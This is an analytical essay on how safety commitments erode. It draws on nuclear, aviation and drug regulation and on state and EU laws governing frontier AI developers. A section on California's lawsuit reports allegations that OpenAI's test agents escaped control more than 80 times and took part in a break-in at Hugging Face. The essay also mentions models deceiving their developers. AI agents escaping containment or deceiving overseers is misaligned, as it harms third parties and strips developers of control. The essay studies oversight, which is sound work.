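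Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the body that regulates American stockbrokers (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. But much of FINRA's power comes from the government. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, FINRA can fine them or bar them from the industry, and a federal agency supervises FINRA itself. An AI version without that backing would have to persuade developers to join and could not stop them from leaving.

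### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies' leaders illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to rivals slowing down together, but not to a company doing so by itself. They also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

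American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors almost automatically, including those to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Safety is a weak defence for restricting competition itself. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures.

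To win, the subscribers would have to prove an agreement. It is not obvious that three executives made one by publicly praising an essay by a fourth, especially since none of the four promised a particular delay at the time. A real pact to postpone new models would be much riskier. According to an article in Lawfare, a coordinated pause presents the antitrust problem in its sharpest form.

Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem and wanted the government to mediate safety talks between companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI could start work without waiting for an exemption or a new law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

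Altman is right about most of what INPO does. Developers can admit outside evaluators, report accidents and share methods for testing models without agreeing on how fast to develop them. These activities still carry some legal risk, and Felstead argues that uncertainty alone may discourage useful cooperation. The government could reduce that uncertainty without granting an exemption. Another article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance confirming that they would judge honest safety research under the rule of reason.

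Amodei has the better argument on an agreed pace, because guidance might not protect a pact that limits output. INPO is a poor precedent, since it never needed its members to sell less electricity. But a waiver for such talks could be abused, because companies allowed to discuss when to release a model could easily move on to prices or ways to keep out smaller rivals. Congress could require that an official attend and that the agreement be published, and let the waiver expire after a year or two. The government's presence would protect customers and give the companies some reason to keep their agreement, though Amodei wrote that the government would not need to take part in the talks.

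## Regulators under commercial and political pressure

INPO relied on the NRC to shut down Peach Bottom, and other safeguards also tend to need a government agency behind them. The agency has its own safety commitment, usually written into the law that created it, and can lose that commitment much as a company can. Companies complain to it about delays, politicians want cheaper power or faster cures, and it may rely on the industry for expertise and money. Regulatory capture can happen without bribery or anyone deciding to put the public at risk.

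### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both develop and regulate civilian nuclear power. This seemed reasonable while there was hardly any industry to oversee, but in the late 1960s utilities ordered dozens of reactors, many of them several times larger than any then running. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of nuclear regulation records that the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600% between 1965 and 1970, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%, so the caseload per employee became almost five times as large. The average time to process a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months, and one utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition.

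Larger reactors were also harder to make safe. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the core can melt. Engineers had expected the containment building to hold a melted core. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, doubted that it would in the new designs and pressed the AEC to investigate. In 1967 an AEC task force agreed that a molten core might break through. Public safety now depended on the emergency cooling system, which nobody had tested realistically. Yet the AEC moved money from emergency cooling research to the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses.

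In tests in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971, researchers heated a model core nine inches long, let its water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam blocked the coolant, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The results cast doubt on the calculations the AEC was using to predict that emergency cooling would work in a real reactor. They did not prove that it would fail, because a real core was 12 feet long and the model differed in other ways.

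The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued interim standards for emergency cooling, a step it had decided on before its own study was complete. That month it also stopped paying for experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where fuel rods had swollen and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the maximum the new standards allowed. The laboratory's head of nuclear safety research replied that he and his colleagues were "astounded".

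Accounts differ on how much the standards cost the industry. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter written while the AEC still existed, every reactor that was running or awaiting a licence could meet them. The NRC's history notes that some plants would have had to reduce their power.

The AEC's staff imposed many safety requirements that the industry opposed, and in June 1971 the agency proposed cutting the radioactivity that plants could release by a factor of about 100. But because the AEC was also promoting nuclear power, it had a strong reason to settle the cooling question quickly and quietly. A public argument could delay licences and lose the breeder programme its support in Congress. That argument began anyway after the Union of Concerned Scientists publicised the Idaho tests. The AEC then held 135 days of hearings, which revealed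 that its own experts were divided, and it made small but important changes to the standards.

By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that the same agency should not both promote and regulate it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Critics wanted a stricter regulator, while President Nixon wanted faster licensing after the Arab oil embargo. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) recounts how Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the NRC opened on January 19, 1975. A separate agency took over research and development, so officials promoting reactors could no longer easily overrule those responsible for safety.

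But the NRC inherited the AEC's unanswered questions, and the accident at Three Mile Island came only four years after the split. The split also did not stop companies from arguing that safety cost too much, as FirstEnergy did over Davis-Besse.

### Fukushima and the regulator inside the industry ministry

Japan had not made a similar split. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside electricity to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). A tsunami flooded the emergency generators less than an hour later. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), from a parliamentary inquiry,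 called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

TEPCO and NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all the plant's electricity if it reached the site, which stood ten metres above the sea. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used a government earthquake forecast to calculate that a wave might reach 15.7 metres. Managers asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question further instead of building new defences, and told NISA about the 15.7-metre figure only four days before the disaster. The society's existing method had produced a much lower estimate. The inquiry found that power companies had been improperly involved in choosing that method and that NISA had adopted it without checking whether it was valid.

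TEPCO also put off work to protect the plant against earthquakes. Under guidelines from 2006, it had to check its reactors against a stricter standard by June 2009. It learned from its early checks that it would need to reinforce many parts of the plant, and decided on its own to move the deadline to January 2016. When the earthquake came, it had not reinforced any of the three reactors that later melted down. NISA knew that TEPCO was behind schedule but gave it no specific instructions.

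The regulator sometimes asked the companies to justify its decisions. For example, NISA told them they did not need to plan for a complete loss of power, then asked them to write a report explaining why. The inquiry had to use its legal powers to get evidence of this.

The inquiry attributed the regulatory capture partly to officials' lack of expertise, since officials who cannot judge the evidence must rely on the companies. The companies opposed new rules because these could interrupt production and help people who were suing them. NISA also had a motive to resist strict new rules, because it had assured the public that the plants were safe and such rules would have implied that they were not.

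Some people dispute that TEPCO should have foreseen the tsunami. Its managers argued that the 2008 calculation rested on an unreliable forecast, and in March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives charged with negligence. But convicting someone of a crime requires much stronger evidence than ordering a company to move its generators to higher ground.

The inquiry's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed Japanese habits of obedience and reluctance to question authority. This explanation is less convincing, because another Japanese company's plant at Onagawa was closer to the earthquake and came through safely. Its builders had put it almost 15 metres above the sea. In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with a new authority attached to the environment ministry.

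### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new design. For decades it appointed engineers at the manufacturers to approve some of the work on its behalf. A 2005 rule let manufacturers choose and manage these engineers themselves, and Boeing did so from 2009. About 1,500 Boeing employees eventually worked in this system, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw them.

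Delegation saves the FAA staff and money. The agency's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Company engineers also know the aircraft best. But they may have to delay their employer's product, which gives them a conflict of interest. AI laws will create the same conflict if they rely on developers' own tests.

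Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after its rival Airbus had won large orders for a more fuel-efficient version of the A320. The MAX's bigger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. Boeing also promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training. If the FAA required it, Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft, or $150 million on the airline's first order.

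In September 2020, the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee published the results of an 18-month investigation. It described several ways in which cost and schedule had influenced the design:

- In 2013 Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function could lead to more certification work and training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing engineer who represented the FAA agreed.
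- In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged that the result would be catastrophic. Some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about this, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.
- Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful. The FAA official who let the company leave it out of the pilots' manual did not know about the change.
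- In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the FAA's representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. On October 29, 2018, a faulty reading caused it to push a Lion Air plane's nose down repeatedly until the plane crashed into the Java Sea. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on March 10, 2019, for much the same reason. The two accidents killed 346 people.

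The House investigators blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". They also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists, including on how well the rudder cables were protected if an engine broke apart. In January 2020, a panel appointed by the transportation secretary had been much less critical, concluding that the FAA had followed its procedures and supporting delegation. Both can be right about the procedures. The more serious problem was that the people who knew what MCAS did worked for Boeing, and the FAA could follow every step without learning it from them.

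In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to approve each representative individually and prohibiting companies from interfering with the representatives' work. The FAA had already stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX.

On January 5, 2024, a panel filling an unused doorway blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the four bolts securing the panel and never put them back. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and also found the FAA's oversight ineffective. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, admitted that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too much on auditing paperwork.

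The FAA sent more inspectors to the factories and limited production to 38 MAX aircraft a month. In September 2025 it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly because a Boeing employee had pressed one of the FAA's representatives to approve an aircraft that did not meet standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The proposed fine was far less than the price of one MAX. That month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some final certificates, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. In October it raised the production limit to 42. The FAA said that sharing the certification work would free its inspectors to watch aircraft being built. That could improve safety if the inspectors find more faults on the factory floor than they would have in a final check.

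### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A deadline can also weaken scrutiny, even if officials remain independent of the companies they regulate. In 1992 Congress let the FDA, the American drug regulator, charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to decide on most applications within a fixed time, now six months for priority drugs and ten for most others. By 2008 the fees paid for about half of the FDA's $680 million budget for reviewing new drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, no law punishes the FDA for missing a deadline, but Congress considers the agency's record when renewing its power to collect fees.

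Patients had good reason to want faster reviews. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. If a new drug saves 1,000 lives a year, getting it to patients 14 months sooner saves almost 1,200 people.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, examined whether drugs approved just before a review deadline were less safe. Of the 313 drugs the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004, 97 were approved in the last two months before a deadline. Of those 97, 14% later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of the others. A severe problem meant withdrawal, as with Vioxx, or a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label.

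The FDA disputed these figures. Douglas Throckmorton, one of its senior officials, said the agency had tried to confirm them and failed, as IN VIVO Blog (2008) reported. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said that the FDA's own records had missed many too. He published his data and a 151-page memo with corrected results, which KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* summarises:

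| | Drugs approved near a deadline | With severe problems | Other drugs | With severe problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 97 | 14% | 216 | 3% |
| July 2008, corrected | 88 | 15% | 226 | 5% |

After the correction, the rate of severe problems near a deadline was still three times the rate for other drugs, down from nearly five times. About 13 of the 88 drugs near a deadline had problems, compared with the four or five expected at the lower rate. Chance alone would produce a difference this large no more than about one time in 100.

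This still does not prove that hurrying caused the problems. A drug with worrying side effects might take longer to review, and so be more likely to remain undecided as the deadline nears. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) partly addressed this by matching similar drugs and studying a longer period. It found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that those drugs again had more safety problems. The evidence suggests that a deadline leaves less time for the final stage of a review, when officials agree on the label and decide how to warn doctors about risks.

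The FDA is like the plant manager with two tasks, because a missed deadline is much easier to see than a poor decision. Deadlines could still prevent more deaths than they cause, especially if the FDA could extend one by a few weeks when only the warnings were left to settle.

### The president's order to the NRC

In Executive Order 14300, issued on May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump set deadlines for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), including 18 months to decide on any application to build and run a new reactor. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order called for a cap on those fees to enforce the deadlines, so a long review could cost the agency money. Trump also told the NRC to rewrite its regulations, cut back its advisory committee and reconsider two principles of radiation protection. Three weeks later he dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson,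 without giving a specific reason, which gave the others reason to expect that he might remove them too.

By late 2026 much of the rewriting was still at the proposal stage. According to Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026), in July the NRC published a 553-page plan to overhaul licensing. A broader set of proposals in September also covered the oversight of existing plants.

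On October 22, the NRC completed its first major change to the reactor rules under the order. The change lets companies support an application with data from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has already tested. In July 2025, E&E News had reported that an official from Trump's cost-cutting team told the NRC it would be expected to "rubber stamp" such reactors. Under the final rule, however, companies must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). If the NRC checks those differences properly, the rule can save time without lowering protection.

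A rule announced on November 12 is more worrying. It limits the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had warned the AEC about meltdowns, to reviewing "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies and other important safety issues. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the change will help the NRC meet the order's deadlines. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports it, and reviewing routine applications may well waste experts' time. But the reactors that alarmed the committee in the 1960s were mostly larger versions of familiar designs. Under the new rule, the committee could still take up such a problem as an emerging safety issue, but only if someone noticed it first.

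### What too much caution costs

Reformers argue that the NRC has reduced tiny risks at great expense and ignored the harm done by the power plants that run in place of reactors. The research site Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths for each terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution. Its figure for nuclear power is 0.03, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor produces about eight terawatt-hours a year. If it would have replaced coal, each year of unnecessary delay therefore costs about

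8 × 25 = 200 lives

The number would be much lower if the reactor replaced gas, wind or a modern coal plant with good filters. Even so, a regulator that counts only the deaths a reactor might cause will demand too much. The AEC's critics accused it of the opposite error, counting only the benefits.

The NRC may not be what prevents companies from building reactors. Between 2012 and 2018 it issued licences for 14 large ones, and companies finished only two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. High construction costs and cheap natural gas discouraged companies from finishing the rest. A faster review would help small companies that are running out of money, but it would not have made most of those 14 reactors profitable.

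### AI companies and the demand for power

In a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf quote a forecast that AI will raise data centres' demand for power by 160% by 2030, and argue that AI companies' claims of urgency have put unprecedented pressure on regulators to abandon established safety standards. They also worry about conflicts of interest, because some AI companies invest in the reactor companies that they hope will supply their power.

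The order gives this argument some support, since Trump named AI among the industries that nuclear energy could power. But the pressure is older than the AI boom. Utilities were complaining about slow licensing in the 1960s, and Congress passed a law with broad support in 2024 to make the NRC more efficient. AI companies have probably strengthened a campaign that would have existed without them. They may also gain little from it soon, since Guerra and Khlaaf point out that reactors often take ten to 20 years to develop and the companies want the extra power by 2028.

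The critics' strongest case concerns the two principles of radiation protection that Trump told the NRC to reconsider. The first is the assumption that even a small dose slightly raises the risk of cancer. The second is that companies must keep doses as low as they reasonably can, even below the legal limit. Scientists have argued about small doses for decades because any effect is too small to measure easily, and Guerra and Khlaaf say that nobody has a well-tested replacement for either principle. The NRC could justify allowing higher doses with new evidence that they are harmless. Relaxing the limits because data centres are short of electricity would be erosion, since the shortage has no bearing on whether higher doses are harmless.

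## Laws that hold AI developers to their published commitments

State legislators have started making it illegal for AI developers to break the safety frameworks they had already published, though no American agency licenses AI models the way the NRC licenses reactors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first of these laws, California's SB 53, on September 29, 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A developer that ignored its own framework used to risk mainly its reputation, but now California can sue it for the breach itself.

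### What the four sets of rules require

SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Only those with revenue above $500 million a year need a framework, which must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, outside testing, security and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law is about catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

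New York copied most of this in its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, but it also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write further rules and charges developers for its costs.

Illinois added a yearly outside audit in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with its duties, which include following its own framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification.

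The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, whether or not they have promised to. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign must show compliance in some other way.

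| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework? | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ calculations and revenue above $500 million | The same, if the model is developed or used in New York | The same as California | Under the code, signatories with a model that poses "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
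| What must they publish? | The framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary of the audit and a redacted copy | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| How must they explain a revision? | A justification within 30 days | The same | The same | A change log that says how and why the framework changed |
| Who checks? | The attorney general, without routine audits | The new office and the attorney general | A yearly auditor, the state emergency agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office, with outside evaluators in most cases |
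| What can a breach cost? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| When does it apply? | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

At the rate Anthropic was earning in July, $1 million is about eight minutes' revenue, while 3% of a year's revenue is nearly $2 billion. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that none of the three state laws gives an official.

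### Deleting a promise under SB 53

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that, before each release, outside biologists will spend four weeks testing whether the new model could help someone make a biological weapon. When a rival is about to launch, the developer deletes the promise. Within 30 days it publishes the new text with a one-sentence justification: "This change reflects our evolving approach to evaluation."

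The developer has obeyed the law. SB 53 does not specify what a justification must contain, so the attorney general cannot reject this one for being empty, and he cannot order the company to restore the promise. What he can do depends on how the company goes about the change:

| What the developer does | What the attorney general can do under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Skips the test while the promise is still in force | Sue for a breach of the framework |
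| Deletes the promise and publishes the new text and a reason on time | Nothing, however weak the reason |
| Publishes the new text late or without a reason | Sue for failing to publish |
| Removes every mention of outside testing | Sue, because the framework must cover that subject |
| Claims that the biologists never found a problem, when they had | Sue for a misleading statement, unless it was made reasonably and in good faith |

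The company can avoid the fourth problem by writing that it will use outside testers "where appropriate". SB 53 still requires it to disclose how far outside testers were involved, so an attentive reader could discover that none had tested the model. But the company can wait until the day of release to publish this, when it is too late to insist on a test beforehand.

The 30 days allowed for publishing changes create another problem. If the developer deletes the promise on March 1 and releases the model on March 5, the public may not see the new framework until March 31. The law does not specify which version binds the company in between. The attorney general could argue that the published version does, but a court would have to decide.

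The developer might also delete the promise along with many other edits and justify them all with one paragraph about simplification. SB 53 requires a justification for a "material modification" but does not define the term or require a list of changes, so the silent revisions Zhu counted could continue under this law.

### Why a developer might promise less

A law that punishes only broken promises gives companies a reason to make fewer of them. Suppose the four-week test brings the developer $5 million of extra business with each model, but one model in ten is so urgent that a four-week delay would cost $500 million.

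If the fine is $1 million, the developer can make the promise, break it for the urgent model and pay the fine. This costs an average of $100,000 per model, far less than the promise earns. If the fine is $2 billion, the developer would never break the promise, but keeping it would cost an average of $50 million per model in lost sales. That is ten times what the promise earns, so the developer would not make the promise at all.

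SB 53 limits this problem by listing subjects that every framework must cover, but a developer can cover a subject without committing to much. It is hard to tell whether the law has already had this effect. Anthropic dropped most of its pause commitment in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, but it gave other reasons, and developers had been weakening their frameworks before the law existed.

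### Minimum standards, licences, audits and lists of changes

**Minimum standards** directly address developers' incentive to weaken their published commitments. If the law required four weeks of testing by outside biologists, a developer could not avoid the expense by deleting that commitment from its policy. But legislators would have to choose the right test, and it might be obsolete within a year. The EU's broad duty to reduce severe risks avoids this problem but leaves more room for argument about what the duty requires. British employers must meet a similar standard, which is to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable".

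**Licensing** would require a developer to get permission before releasing a model, or even before training one. The developer would have to prove that the model was safe, as NASA's managers should have had to prove that Challenger was safe to launch. Licensing is also the slowest option and the one that depends most on the regulator's competence. New York and Illinois will require large developers to file a statement of their ownership and contacts, but nobody will judge a model's safety before accepting the statement.

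**Audits** can reveal that a company has starved a commitment of resources, which comparing documents cannot. In Illinois, an auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. But the audit measures the company against its own framework, so a company can improve its result by promising less. The company also chooses its auditor and may forbid note-taking or require the auditor to work on the company's premises. These restrictions protect secrets, but they could make a careful audit harder.

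The easiest reform would be to require developers to publish an itemised list of changes, showing the old and new wording of every commitment they had weakened, moved or removed, with a reason for each. This would stop developers from burying one important deletion among forty edits, though it would not stop erosion itself. New York may not need a new law to require such a list, because its office can already consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency.

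A list of commitments would work well with minimum standards. The standards would limit how far a company could weaken its commitments, and the list would show any changes above that minimum. Outsiders would still need audits or information from staff to know whether the company was doing what it had promised.

### Protection for staff who report danger

An employee may be the only person who can tell the attorney general that a developer has cut a four-week test to four days. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can investigate. Developers may not use contracts to silence them.

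The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. They must also share reports with directors each quarter, but not with any director accused in the report.

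These protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who overhears that the company has skipped a test must rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also does not protect someone who goes to a journalist. If the company has lawfully deleted the promise, there is no breach to report, so an employee would be protected only with reasonable cause to believe that the danger itself was specific and substantial.

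Illinois protects the same group but lacks California's rule on proof. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, though the state's general labour law protects employees who report illegal or dangerous conduct. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

### Misled investors and customers

Older laws against deception also apply to safety promises. American securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about anything important to the value of their shares. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that, after the first 737 MAX crash, it had misled investors about the plane's safety. Now that Anthropic is listed, its investors could sue on similar grounds if it claimed to have run tests it had skipped.

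But investors can recover only their own losses. If a dangerous shortcut raised the share price, they would have no losses to recover, even if it put other people at risk. Courts also tend to dismiss vague claims such as "safety is our priority" as sales talk. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives companies a reason to be honest, but also another reason to be vague.

Consumer law can cost a company more. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can consider how many people a statement reached. If a court counted 400,000 misled customers as separate violations, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion.

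### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under this law on November 16, 2026, over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the unfair competition law and the state's public nuisance law, not SB 53.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, though it knew its safeguards were inadequate. He says the company removed protections from the models it was testing, missed or ignored signs that the models had escaped, and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He blames a culture that put growth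 and rapid development ahead of safety.

No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, the case would be a clear example of erosion, because OpenAI would have left its assurances in place while providing less protection than they described.

The nuisance claim does not depend on a promise, so OpenAI could not have avoided it by publishing a weaker framework. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety, and a court can order whoever caused it to fix it. However, the law is unpredictable. California courts held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint they knew was dangerous, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim over opioids in 2021.

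SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death, injury or a catastrophe, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Many escapes would fall outside that definition. Bonta had to use subpoenas to get information from OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports Bonta's complaint that the company answered with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

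### What Anthropic and Amodei have proposed

Anthropic supported all three state laws, but by June 2026 it thought they were no longer enough. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the US government be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

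In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a system for testing AI models, which he compares to the FAA's certification of aircraft. A government agency, or private organisations that it authorises and inspects, would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Officials would have the power to block models, and he wants safeguards to stop them from using it for political favouritism.

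Boeing's record with the FAA shows that it matters a great deal who does the testing. Anthropic's plan would require evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the plan would also rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that a developer could not choose a lenient one. Illinois's law has no such system.

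The plan would have done little about the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved. A power to block a release comes too late if a model does harm inside the company or escapes from a test. Amodei's proposals in November would apply earlier, during development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human guidance, and a controlled pace of development.

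**Embedded evaluators** are outsiders who work inside a company, and Anthropic already hosts them voluntarily. They could notice that a safety team had lost its computing power, or that a four-week test now took four days, months before a yearly auditor arrived. They might also come to see the company's habits as normal, as NASA's reviewers did, so a law should require them to rotate and let them report directly to a regulator. A legal duty to host them would prevent Anthropic from removing them when they became inconvenient, and would apply to rivals that had never invited them.

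### Objections to stricter laws

Strict rules could entrench the companies that ask for them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 4% of it on compliance, while Anthropic would spend about 0.03%. Revenue thresholds protect smaller companies but also exempt a start-up that has raised billions of dollars and sold nothing. Anthropic's alternative threshold, based on research spending, would close that gap. A government could also reduce the burden on newcomers by paying for some of the evaluations.

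A shortage of expertise is harder to fix. California's incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need to make good decisions, and officials who depend on companies for that information are easier for the industry to capture. New York and Illinois will charge developers for the cost of oversight, but they would still have to compete with AI companies' salaries to hire specialists.

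Congress could also override the state laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The three laws use nearly identical definitions, though companies complain about different rules in each state and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". The main differences are Illinois's audits and the deadline for reporting an incident, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. A developer could meet all three deadlines by reporting within 72 hours.

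In June Anthropic was willing to let Congress override state safety laws if the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposal. By November Amodei wanted any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" in most areas. His later position is safer until Congress agrees on strong rules, because a weak federal law that cancelled Illinois's audits would leave less protection than no federal law.

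The worry that China will catch up is a weak objection to a law like SB 53. Writing a justification does not slow a company down, and the RAISE Act also covers foreign developers whose models operate in New York. The worry is a better objection to blocking releases or limiting the pace of training, which could delay developers by months. A government considering such a delay would need its own evaluators to judge how dangerous the next model was, so that it didn't have to rely on the developer.
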